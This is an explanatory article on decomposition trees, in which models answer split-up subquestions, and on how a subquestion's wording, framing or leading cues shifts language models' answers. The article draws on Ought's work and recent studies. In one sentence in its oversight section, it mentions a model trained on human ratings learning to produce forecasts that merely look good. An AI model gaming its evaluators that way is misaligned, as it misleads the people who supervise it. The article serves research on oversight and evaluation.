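# How the wording of subquestions changes language models' answers in decomposition trees

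## What is a decomposition tree, and why does a subquestion's wording matter in it?

A decomposition tree is a way of answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. The worker given the top question, called the root question, writes subquestions, hands each to a separate worker, and builds an answer from the replies. Those workers may split their own questions in turn. Each node in the tree is one worker answering one question. The node that writes a subquestion is the parent, and the node that answers it is the child. In early experiments the workers were people, but now they are often calls to a language model, and a model often writes the subquestions too. Rewording a question can change a language model's answer, and the subquestion's wording may be nearly all the child has to go on.

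Ought, a non-profit AI lab, gave a small example in an online question session in August 2022. The root question is "Was this a double-blind study?", meaning one in which neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. It splits into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. The question about participants leads to whether there was a placebo, and eventually to whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. A worker can answer that last question after reading only that paragraph.

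Ought studied such trees under the name factored cognition. The thought experiment in Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts with a person who has 15 minutes, a computer, and 100 fast copies of themselves to delegate tasks to. Each copy also has 15 minutes. This person can clearly answer more than they could alone. Each copy then gets 100 copies of its own, and so on. The question is which tasks such a system could do and which it still could not.

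In a May 2018 talk, Ought described a working version in which each question gets its own workspace, and a different person works in each one for a short time, such as 15 minutes. That person can reply, take notes on a scratchpad, or ask subquestions. Workers pass only questions down the tree and only answers back up, though either may include pointers, which are references to things too big to paste in, such as a book. The workers are deliberately isolated so that nobody spends long enough on the problem to build up a private understanding of it, and the written record holds all the reasoning that passed between them.

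### Why oversight researchers wanted trees, and why models took over the work

Interest in trees comes largely from a worry about supervising capable AI. Developers often train models by rewarding outputs that people rate highly, which works if people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) gives long-range forecasts as a case where they can't. The quality of a forecast depends on its assumptions and reasoning, and a model trained on ratings may learn to produce forecasts that merely look good. The paper proposes process supervision instead, in which the model works through steps that a person can understand and check. A tree supplies such steps. Ought argued in 2018 that any bad outcome would then have to come from a sequence of steps that people endorsed, but conceded that this is far from a guarantee.

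Trees can also be used to train models. In iterated amplification, proposed by the researcher Paul Christiano, a model learns to imitate the answers a whole tree produces, and copies of that model then answer the subquestions in the next tree.

Wording matters because both uses need the individual steps to be sound. A supervisor may approve a sensible subquestion and a sensible answer without any way of knowing that an equally sensible phrasing would have produced the opposite answer.

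Ought always meant to automate the workers, and its experiments with people show why. Ought (2018) reported that reading-comprehension questions that took one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in a tree. In an extreme case described in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), one tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and never produced an answer at the root. People also sometimes misread questions, so Ought began looking into giving the same subtask to several people and taking a vote. It kept using people because machine learning was not yet good enough at open-ended reasoning.

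Early attempts with models gave poor results. The research group EleutherAI had GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, split up nested arithmetic functions and recombine them. GPT-3 got 2.8% right when it answered directly, 22.0% with one layer of splitting, and 0.9% with three layers. The final answer was right only if every step was. By August 2022 Ought still judged models "barely capable enough to be acceptable stand-ins for crowd workers." Reppert and colleagues then used models as the workers on questions about medical trials, with people designing most of the splits. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing a trial's placebo, and from 53% to 70% at evaluating whether participants stuck to the treatment.

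In newer systems, the model also does the splitting. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long text outside the model and let a root model write code that calls further models on pieces of it. They do this because the whole text may not fit in one model's context (the text it can read at once). With GPT-5 at the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the child, the score on a task that requires comparing pairs of entries across a long text rose from 0.1 to 58.0 out of 100. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a similar design, in which a lead model writes tasks for subagents with separate contexts, and warns of a "telephone game" in which each handoff loses information. The trees now in use often have little to do with oversight, but wording matters in them for the same reason, because each child works in isolation.

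### What the child cannot see

For example, a root question about a dietary supplement might be "Does this trial support the claim that creatine improves memory?" The parent gives one child the trial's methods and results and asks, "Was the sample large enough?"

Someone who knows the root question can work out that "large enough" means large enough to detect an improvement of the size claimed. Without the root question, a reader might take it to mean large enough to represent the general population, or large by the standards of the field. All of these readings are reasonable, and they can lead to different answers.

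Many designs don't show the child the questions further up the tree. In the code in Ought's *Answering subquestions*, part of a 2022 tutorial on building trees out of model calls, the child's prompt contains only an instruction to answer and the subquestion. Ought knew this was a limitation, and the first exercise in its *Recursive amplification* is to give the child those higher questions.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, define the handoff exactly. Suppose the parent has written some text *y* and then calls a child with the subquestion *q*. The child starts from *q* alone, does its reasoning, and returns an answer, *F*(*q*). The parent then carries on from

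*y* ∥ *F*(*q*),

where ∥ means that one text follows the other. The child's reasoning is gone. By default *q* is gone too, so the parent has the reply without a record of how it put the question. Yang and colleagues also define two milder variants. One shows every child the root prompt ahead of its own question. The other keeps the subquestion in the parent's text, which becomes *y* ∥ *q* ∥ *F*(*q*), although the child still starts from *q* alone. The models in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) likewise give each child a fresh context that holds only the subproblem.

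In the basic design, the subquestion affects everything above it only through its answer. If the child interprets "large enough" as "representative" and returns "yes", the parent treats that "yes" as a statement about detecting an effect, and nothing in the reply shows the mistake.

A human assistant would probably just ask what the parent meant. Ought's 2018 talk mentions clarifying questions only as a possible extra, and in the basic model of Yang and colleagues, a child can only call children of its own or return an answer. The child sees only the question, so it also can't tell whether a word was meant as emphasis, which a colleague who had followed the discussion would know. If the parent writes "Was the sample really large enough?", the word "really" may reflect something suspicious that the parent read elsewhere in the paper, in which case the child should look harder, or it may be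 filler.

Isolation also has a benefit. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, answering each subquestion in a new context makes stray cues in the root question less likely to sway the child's answer. Showing the child the root question might therefore supply missing context but also let those cues influence its answer again.

People also struggle to judge one step of a tree in isolation. Ought (2020) had participants judge arguments about film reviews, with each judge seeing only one step. Across 207 steps in 49 of the larger trees, judges disagreed widely about how likely the same claim was to be true, and many steps required them to weigh fine points of phrasing. One false claim was that a film featured "high-school activists". The supporting quotes used the words "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer had meant for immature adults, but a judge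 who saw only the quotes could easily take them literally. The process wrongly rejected 12 true claims, and Ought attributed three of these errors partly to ambiguous or poorly defined claims in the tree. These results only suggest that wording matters, because Ought varied the judges but never the phrasing, and so the effect of wording can't be separated from differences between judges.

### Four ways to reword one subquestion

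To measure how much wording itself matters, a researcher has to reword a subquestion without changing its correct answer. In the notation above, a child is sensitive to wording if *q* and a reworded *q*′ have the same correct answer but *F*(*q*) and *F*(*q*′) differ. Checking that a rewording keeps the same correct answer takes some care.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the creatine trial needed 36 people to detect the improvement in question, recruited 40, and analysed the 32 who finished. Suppose also that the child knows the purpose and the required number, so "large enough" has only one meaning. The correct answer to "Was the sample large enough?" is then no.

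| Kind of rewording | Example | Is the correct answer still the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | "Did the study analyse enough participants?" | Yes |
| Answer format or option order | "Was the sample (a) large enough or (b) too small?", then the same with the options swapped | Yes, though the letter changes |
| Framing | "Of 40 participants, 32 finished. Was the sample large enough?" against "Of 40 participants, 8 dropped out. Was the sample large enough?" | Yes |
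| Leading wording | "The sample was large enough, wasn't it?" | Yes |
| Presupposing wording | "How much does the large sample strengthen the result?" | No, this is another question |

A plain paraphrase should keep the original question's meaning without suggesting anything, but a one-word change can easily alter that meaning. The correct answer to "Did the study recruit enough participants?" is yes, because the trial recruited 40, though the question looks like a harmless variant of the original. A child that answers no to the original and yes to this version is correct both times. Researchers who generate paraphrases in bulk risk counting such cases as sensitivity to wording unless somebody checks them.

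Swapping the order of two options is one of the cleanest tests, because the options themselves stay the same. Changing the answer format is riskier. If the paper never said how many people finished, the right answer would be "the paper doesn't say", but a model told to answer yes or no couldn't give it. If the model is asked for a score from 0 to 100 instead, the researcher has to set a cut-off before comparing answers, to decide whether a score such as 45 counts as "no".

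Framing changes how a question presents the same facts. The two versions in the table contain the same information, since 32 finishers out of 40 means 8 dropouts. A child that answers them differently is therefore responding to presentation. If only one version mentioned the dropouts, the child would be responding to evidence, as it should. "Was the sample too small?" is another reframing. It leaves the verdict on the trial unchanged but changes the correct answer from "no" to "yes", so anyone comparing answers has to reverse it first.

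Leading and presupposing questions both push towards an answer, but they test different things. "The sample was large enough, wasn't it?" invites agreement, but it is still about the size of the sample, and the correct answer is still no. This makes it a demanding test of wording sensitivity. "How much does the large sample strengthen the result?" presupposes that the sample is large and is about something else, so a good reply would reject the premise. Whether models do that is worth measuring, but it shows how well they catch false premises, and a researcher can't score it by checking that the answer matches the original "no".

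In *Asking subquestions*, part of Ought's tutorial, a parent changes the question in this way. The model was told to split "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?" into subquestions that stand alone. It produced both "How does creatine affect cognition?" and "What are the benefits of creatine on cognition?", which presupposes that there are benefits. In the run that Ought printed, the answer to the neutral version was that the evidence was mixed. The answer to the version about benefits was that creatine had been shown to improve cognitive function in healthy adults, without any mention of studies that found no effect. Such a slant need not reach the final answer. In a separate run in Ought's *One-step amplification*, the parent received each subquestion along with its answer, and the final answer still called the effect mixed.

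One run of a 2022 tutorial shows very little about models in general. It is also a poor test of wording sensitivity, since it is somewhat reasonable for a child asked for benefits to list benefits. A slanted answer does the same harm to the person relying on the tree whether the problem is in the child or the parent's question, but the repair differs. If the child's answer changes between two wordings that have the same correct answer, the problem is in the child. If the parent's question presupposes what it was meant to find out, making the child insensitive to phrasing would not help, and the parent has to ask a different question.

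## How far does a plain paraphrase move a model's answer?

Rewording a question without changing its meaning usually moves a model's average accuracy by a few percentage points. A larger share of individual answers change, because a new wording corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. The measured effect depends on how researchers score the answers and whether they account for answers that change even when the question is repeated word for word.

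### How to measure the effect

Suppose a researcher gives a model the details of two trials and asks whether each sample was large enough. One was, and the other was too small. The researcher puts the question in two wordings, A and B, and repeats each many times. These invented figures show how often the model replies "yes":

| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (large enough) | 90% | 70% |
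| Second trial (too small) | 10% | 30% |

The model is right 90% of the time with wording A and 70% of the time with wording B. Researchers call the gap between the best and worst wording the spread, which here is 20 percentage points.

The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes between two wordings. If the researcher asks about the first trial once in each wording, the answers differ when wording A gets a yes and B gets a no (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27), or when A gets a no and B gets a yes (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07). The flip rate is therefore 34%, and it is the same for the second trial.

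Only 4 points of the 34% disagreement between wordings A and B come from the change of wording. The other 30 points are resampling noise. Asking twice in wording A produces two different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and asking twice in wording B does so 42% of the time, for an average of 30%.

In general, if a model says yes with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under the other, the flip rate exceeds the resampling noise by (*p* − *q*)². A model that said yes to the first trial 78% of the time under both wordings would also have a flip rate of about 34%, with no wording effect.

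Many researchers avoid the noise by using deterministic, or greedy, decoding, which makes the model give its most likely output every time. But the flip rate then doesn't show how far the model's probabilities moved. With one-word answers, the model in the table would say "yes" to the first trial under both wordings, so its flip rate would be zero, while a model whose chance of saying yes fell from 51% to 49% would flip every time.

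Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, instead keep the noise and measure it. They split the variance of a model's answers into three parts:

total variance = variance from meaning + variance from wording + resampling noise.

If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the average answer in the example is 0.8 for the first trial and 0.2 for the second. Each is 0.3 away from the overall average of 0.5, so meaning contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the total variance of 0.25. Within each trial, the two wordings average 0.1 above and below that trial's average, so wording contributes 0.1² = 0.01. Noise contributes the remaining 0.15. The shares are 36% for meaning, 4% for wording and 60% for noise. For answers with no natural numerical scale, such as a choice of holiday destination, Kunievsky and Evans do the equivalent calculation with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable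 the answers are.

They applied the method to five open models and 15 everyday estimation questions, such as how many 10-foot trucks it takes to move 150, 500 or 1,000 boxes. They paraphrased each question by having a model translate it through two other languages and back into English, then kept 50 varied versions. Each model answered every version 50 times for each of three quantities. Noise usually made up the largest part of the variance in answers. Wording accounted for less than 10% of the variance in 65 of the 75 combinations of model and question. With 50 answers per wording, chance alone can make wording appear to account for about 2%.

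In one exception, Google's Gemma 3 27B estimated the travel time to Sydney from different cities, and wording accounted for 38% of the variance while the city accounted for 1%. Averaging ten answers to the same wording would cut the variance from noise to a tenth but leave the wording effect unchanged. In a tree where each child answers once, the parent gets both the noise and the wording effect.

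### The early findings

The first alarming measurements of prompt sensitivity came from changes that barely altered the wording. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only a prompt's layout, such as the punctuation after a label like "Passage", the spacing, the capitalization, and whether the options had letters or numerals. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median spread in accuracy across layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The effect persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and in models trained to follow instructions.

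No layout suited every model, so changing the layout could also change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other led by at least 2 points under a different layout about 14% of the time.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models on about 6.5 million examples. A person checked the machine-written paraphrases and rejected 10% of them on one set of tasks and about 16% on another. Changing one word, "excludes", to "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

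Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's *W* to measure whether the models ranked in the same order under different instructions. *W* is 1 when all the rankings agree and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp came first under one instruction and ninth under another.

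Both studies changed something that every example in a task shares, so a bad instruction harms many answers at once and average accuracy moves a lot. If a tree wraps every subquestion in the same fixed prompt, a poor template would likewise affect all the children, whereas rewording one subquestion affects only one child.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

These results depended on fairly rigid scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked whether the model assigned the right option a higher probability than the others. Mizrahi and colleagues required the output to match the expected text exactly on most of their tasks. If a new wording leads a model to write "the second option" instead of "B", exact matching counts a correct answer as wrong.

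Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much the scoring method matters. They ran seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the models once with the usual rules and once with a language model as judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and judged whether the two answers matched in meaning.

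On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat also fell, from 14 points to 2, so the steadiness of newer models doesn't fully explain the improvement.

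A judge isn't always necessary. On a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used an ordinary scoring program that could recognise equivalent expressions. Its results were about as stable as the judge's, so the main problem seems to have been rigid matching.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artifact of evaluation. This convincingly explains the swings in average accuracy, but two kinds of sensitivity remain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the correlation between rankings of the same four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The correlation for all seven models was higher, at 0.90, probably because the stronger closed models stay ahead under any template.

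Individual answers also changed from template to template. Human annotators graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. That share was 88% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and 52% on GPQA Diamond.

In a decomposition tree, each subquestion is usually asked with only one template, so the more useful figure is how often two templates disagree. When one of 12 templates produces a different answer from the rest, 11 of the 66 possible pairs disagree. If that were the case for all of the 27% of questions with mixed answers, two randomly chosen templates would disagree on about 5% of all questions. The agreement statistic that Hua and colleagues report implies an upper limit of about 9%. These rates are much smaller than a 65-point range, but they would still affect a tree with dozens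 of nodes.

The result is also limited because the templates changed the instructions and the presentation of the options but not the question itself. On SimpleQA, most templates only added a sentence such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question" before the question. Hua and colleagues therefore showed that models handle these surrounding changes well, which is weaker evidence about how they handle rewording of the question itself.

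The judge is the right scorer for a tree when a parent model reads the child's answer directly, since the parent can understand "the second option" as well as the judge can. But if the parent has written a program that looks for the letter B, the unexpected phrasing is a real failure, and the stricter scoring is more realistic.

### Rewording the question itself

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions to test 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1. They used two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. The models gave free-form answers with deterministic decoding. Each paraphrase had to differ noticeably from the original and pass two automatic checks of its meaning. People then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases.

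Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 points, but on up to 23% of questions, the original wording got a different mark from the most common one across all the wordings. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into false beliefs, switching from the original wording's mark to the most common one changed the mark on 16% of questions. Accuracy rose by only half a point because the gains and losses almost cancelled.

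Some of these changes matter less than others. Faghih and colleagues marked each answer to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as a change. GPT-3.5's mark changed on 22% of SimpleQA questions, although it got only 9% right with the original wording and 7% by majority. At most 16 of those 22 points can therefore involve a correct answer, and at least 6 must be switches between wrong answers and non-answers. These switches might still matter to the parent question, because a non-answer is much easier to handle than a confident mistake.

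In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both had flip rates of about 19.5% under one type of prompt change, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT lost 8. More of Qwen's flips went from one wrong answer to another. Faghih and colleagues suggest reporting strict accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right in every wording, alongside average accuracy.

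In the same study, all 13 models did worse on average across paraphrases of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by 3 to 6 points. If paraphrasing only added random variation, some models should have improved. Perhaps the paraphrases were slightly harder to follow, or the original problems were in the models' training data. If familiarity with the originals explains the drop, it may not carry over to decomposition trees, where a parent writes a new subquestion that has no familiar original.

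### A recent check that found no reliable shift

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a paraphrase test on newer models in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. They mainly studied what they call Protection Mode, in which a model attends first to a person or animal in no real danger while an object is being damaged. In one of their 285 prompts, a healthy dog is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model must say which it would deal with first.

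To check whether the results depended on the phrasing, the researchers had one model rewrite every prompt, keeping all the facts and both options in their original order. Two other models then judged separately whether each rewrite had the same meaning, kept the constraints, sounded natural and made a real change to the wording. The researchers rejected a rewrite if either judge objected on any of these points. This left 262 rewrites, and the researchers found no change of meaning in the 50 they read themselves.

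Four models then answered each accepted rewrite four times. The table shows the change in the share of answers that put the person or animal first. It also shows how often a model made both choices in four tries at the original wording alone.

| Model | Original prompts with both choices in four tries | Change after paraphrasing, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35% | −3.0 | −6.3 to +0.3 |
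| GLM 5.3 Flash | 38% | +2.1 | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | −1.1 | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 10% | −5.6 | −22.3 to +9.8 |

Every interval includes zero, so Li and colleagues found no reliable shift. The noise column shows why the comparison needed repeated answers. Three of the models often changed their choice without any change in wording, and a researcher who asked once in each version and counted the flips could easily have blamed the paraphrases. (Jev, which returns a structured choice instead of text, also had its option labels swapped between tries, so its figure isn't pure resampling noise.)

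The result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. The intervals for DeepSeek, Kimi and Jev are all consistent with a true drop of 5 points, and Jev's is too wide to support a firm conclusion. The test also compared overall rates, so shifts in opposite directions on different prompts would cancel. The result therefore doesn't contradict Faghih and colleagues, who also found small changes in the average and whose larger figures are for individual questions. Li and colleagues caution that their result doesn't cover every possible rewording.

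Another of their experiments hints at how wording could matter higher in a tree. They took conversations in which a model had already judged the risks correctly, paraphrased those judgments, and asked for the final choice again. Qwen3.5-27B chose the object about 1 percentage point less often. Dots3-note-prev, another recent model, chose it 91% of the time, down from 97%. A parent reading its children's answers is in a similar position, though the model in this experiment read reworded versions of its own judgments.

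### Why do other studies still find larger shifts?

How far a paraphrase moves the answer depends partly on the task. The prompts in Li and colleagues' test contain all the facts the model needs. SimpleQA questions require the model to recall an obscure fact, and Faghih and colleagues found that models often succeed with one wording and fail with another, as if they had the knowledge but couldn't always retrieve it. Kunievsky and Evans found a similar contrast within a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. Wording accounted for 0.6% of the variance when the model worked out how long a supply of tablets would last, and 9% when it estimated the travel time to Sydney, which requires assumptions about flights and connections.

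The shifts can be much larger when the model also has to decide whether to look something up. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) studies systems that make this decision for each question. With GPT-4o mini, human rewrites of the questions cut accuracy from 37% to 24% on one dataset and from 29% to 17% on another. This suggests that a child given the relevant paragraph should be less sensitive to wording than one that has to search or rely on memory.

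Answer format determines what counts as a change. Free answers let a model decline or be vague, while a forced choice hides any shift too small to change which option the model picks. Yes/no questions and the order of options cause other problems.

Larger models generally do better, although size doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare things such as the lengths of two rivers, and separately asked for each length. Small models often contradicted their own figures because they followed superficial cues, such as which river was more famous. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their figures, especially when those were accurate. Asking a model to reason step by step helped at every size.

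Kunievsky and Evans found that wording accounted for a slightly larger share of the variance in larger models' answers. This doesn't necessarily mean that wording moved those answers more, because their total variance can be much smaller. On the Sydney question, wording accounted for 9% of the variance for the 70B Llama and 6% for the 8B version, but the 8B version's total variance was about four times as large. The variance due to wording was therefore less than half as large in the 70B model.

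Results also depend on which paraphrases are chosen. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to write paraphrases that cause factual errors, and counts an error only if a check finds that the meaning is unchanged. Larger models made fewer mistakes on a single paraphrase, but still failed fairly often on the worst of five. Harmful wordings therefore exist even for strong models, though this result doesn't measure how often a parent that isn't looking for them would write one.

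Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, sorted paraphrases by type in a framework called AUGMENT. They tested nine open models of up to 12 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions reworded in five ways: changed prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, formal style, and African American English. Averaged over the five types, accuracy never changed by more than about 2% of its original level on questions about social bias, or 3% on general knowledge. The changes were larger within particular subjects. Switching between active and passive voice lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy in abstract algebra by nearly 12%, while synonyms raised its accuracy in econometrics by almost 6%.

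Some of the apparent sensitivity in the algebra result may come from defective paraphrases. When Chataigner and colleagues compared their automatic filter with human judgments, only 43% of the voice changes that the filter accepted were valid, compared with 93% of the changes to formal style. Some of the invalid paraphrases kept the meaning but were unnatural or altered other words.

A small change in wording can change which answers are sensible, as an example from *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis et al., 2025) shows. The paper's dataset has 11,469 questions, each with nine machine-written variations. One original question asks at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and a variation asks at which "geographical location" they meet. The expected answer to both is Khartoum. The dataset counts "Sudan's confluence" as wrong, although it is a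 fairly sensible reply to the variation.

Even a strict check misses some paraphrases that change a question's meaning. If 5% of paraphrases do this and each question has five paraphrases, about 23% of questions will have at least one bad paraphrase. One bad paraphrase can create a conflict, so this matters most for figures such as Faghih and colleagues' finding that up to 47% of their sets contained conflicting answers. It matters less for their separate figure of 23%, which compares the answer to the original question with the majority answer. They also repeated the check with several judges and reached the same conclusions.

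The studies whose paraphrases were strictly checked for equivalent meaning are the better guide to how a model responds to wording alone. But they probably understate how much answers vary in a real decomposition tree, where a parent may phrase the same subquestion differently on each run and usually nobody checks that the versions mean the same thing.

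## How far do leading and framed questions move a model's answer?

Leading questions can shift a model's answers much more than plain paraphrases can. In one large test, naming a wrong option in the question roughly halved the accuracy of some small models, though it barely affected the largest. The effect also depends on whether the question names a possible answer, gives a reason for one, or reports that somebody believes it. A parent writing subquestions is more likely to do some of these than others.

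### Naming a possible answer

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and simulated robot tasks. Experts in each field determined the correct answers. A language model then drafted slanted versions of the questions, and the experts decided which to accept, for a total of about 54,000. Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered the text questions.

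In one case, someone wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed for good, and asks whom to file against. The model has to put the problem in a legal category. The right one is "courts", since the person is asking about procedure, and a tempting wrong one is "consumer".

Kim and colleagues slant a question toward the wrong category in one of three ways. They name the category in the question, as in "Is this a consumer question?"; they attach a premise that suggests it, telling the model to answer based on "the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently"; or they do both. The premise is true, but it makes the problem sound like a consumer complaint. In a neutral version, they list all four categories and ask which applies.

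With four options to choose from, the models got 55–62% of neutral questions right. They got 70–90% right when the slant favoured the right option, and 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one. The last range understates the harm because it averages over all three places. The table shows each place separately for five of the models.

| Model | Question names the right option | Question names a wrong option | Wrong option named, plus a misleading premise | Misleading premise only |
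|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 28% | 35% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 34% | 39% | 77% |
| Phi-4 14B | 70% | 55% | 56% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 48% | 52% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% | 59% | 67% |

The last column looks odd because a misleading premise should lower accuracy or leave it unchanged, but Mistral 7B scored 85% with one, when no model scored above about 62% on the neutral questions. The templates probably explain this. Kim and colleagues describe the question in this condition as neutral, but the template they print asks "Is this A", based on a premise that favours B, where A is the right answer. If the multiple-choice questions followed that template, they suggested the right answer to the models and gave a bad reason for it.

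The scores therefore aren't evidence that models resist misleading premises. A fairer estimate compares the misleading premise with a helpful one, since the templates name the right option both times. Switching from the helpful premise to the misleading one lowered the nine models' accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Switching the named option from right to wrong, with no premise, lowered it by 6 to 60. Most of the effect came from naming a candidate. Adding a misleading premise to a question that already named a wrong option made little further difference, and slightly raised accuracy in eight of the nine models.

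Larger models followed the named option less, whether it was right or wrong. From the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, accuracy rose from 34% to 61% when the question named a wrong option and fell from 84% to 67% when it named the right one. Both changes are expected if the larger model resists hints more, but they also mean that including a parent's correct guess in the subquestion helps less.

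The robot tasks tested something closer to an instruction from a parent node. GPT-4.1 mini had to plan a household job, such as putting a candle, its holder and a plant container on the living-room table. One version began with a fitting purpose, "For decoration", and another with a mismatched one, "For clearing the table". Across such tasks, the planner completed 58% of the work when the purpose fitted, 53% when it didn't, and 56% with no purpose. A mismatched purpose therefore did some harm, but much less than a wrong option did in the text questions.

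### Why did no model get every version right?

Kim and colleagues also report strict accuracy, which counts a case as correct only if the model answers every version of it correctly. In multiple choice, this ranged from 1% to 35%. On the yes/no versions, the models averaged 52–61% accuracy, but all nine had a strict accuracy of 0%.

Low strict accuracy is less bad than it sounds, because a model must get every version of a case right, and each case has about 63 yes/no versions on average. A model that was right 95% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get all 63 right in only 4% of cases. Half the expected answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would average 50% and have a strict accuracy of zero. The models' averages were not far above 50%, which suggests that many of them had trouble with the yes/no format itself.

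Some of the expected answers are also debatable. The expected answer to "This is not a consumer question, correct?" is "yes", so a model that replied "No, it isn't" would miss it despite having the category right. Another version asks whether the small-claims problem is a courts question, based on the customer's dissatisfaction. The expected answer is "no" because the reason is wrong, but the problem is a courts question, so a model could reasonably take this as a question about the category and say "yes". One such miss reduces the strict score for the whole case to zero.

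Kim and colleagues didn't have people answer the questions, so we don't know whether a careful person would also score 0%. For classic framing in terms of gains and losses, by contrast, psychologists have decades of human data. The models also had to answer immediately, in at most 8 tokens (word fragments) for yes/no questions and 16 for multiple choice, which left no room to reason. Kim and colleagues left step-by-step reasoning and closed models to later work. The 0% figure is therefore weak evidence about how often a current model would change its position on a fact if it had time to reason. The multiple-choice results are better evidence because they avoid the confusion over "yes" and "no".

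Kim and colleagues worked out what strict accuracy would be if a model's errors on different versions of a question were independent, by multiplying together its accuracy on each version. For Llama 3.1 70B, on multiple-choice questions slanted towards a wrong option, this gives 1.5%, but the observed figure was 51.5%. Errors were therefore concentrated in particular cases, and in many others no slant moved the model at all.

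Part of this gap exists only because some cases are easier than others. A model that always got half the cases right and always failed the rest would have a strict accuracy of 50%, even though wording didn't affect its answers at all. Comparing strict accuracy with average accuracy helps separate out the effect of wording. When the slant was only in the question, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 63% and got every version right in 46% of cases. Mistral 7B averaged 43% but got every version right in only 10% of cases, so most of its correct answers depended on the question's wording.

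In a tree, leading wording would then do most of its harm at nodes where the child is uncertain. These nodes are hard for the parent to identify because it receives only one answer to one wording of each subquestion.

### "More" and "less" in a sum

A single word can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the question only requires arithmetic. For *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 pairs of short problems comparing two people, for example by the hours each spends cleaning in a week. The model had to work out both totals and say whether the second person's was more than, less than or equal to the first's.

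A neutral version contained no cue. The others added a cue before or after the problem, either a question, such as "Did Person A spend more", or a hint, such as "Person A often spends more". Some versions used "less" or "equal" instead of "more". Six models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families answered all 14 versions.

To see which way the errors went, Shafiei and colleagues calculated

directional error towards "more" = wrong answers of "more" ÷ problems where "more" is wrong,

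and did the same for "less" and "equal". The table gives the results for two models that had to answer in one word, with the cue after the problem.

| Cue | GPT-4o-mini, towards "more" | GPT-4o-mini, towards "less" | Claude Sonnet 3.7, towards "more" | Claude Sonnet 3.7, towards "less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 27% | 46% | 12% |
| Question with "more" | 82% | 16% | 20% | 47% |
| Question with "less" | 13% | 83% | 31% | 41% |
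| Hint with "more" | 96% | 4% | 25% | 46% |
| Hint with "less" | 0.5% | 98% | 58% | 20% |

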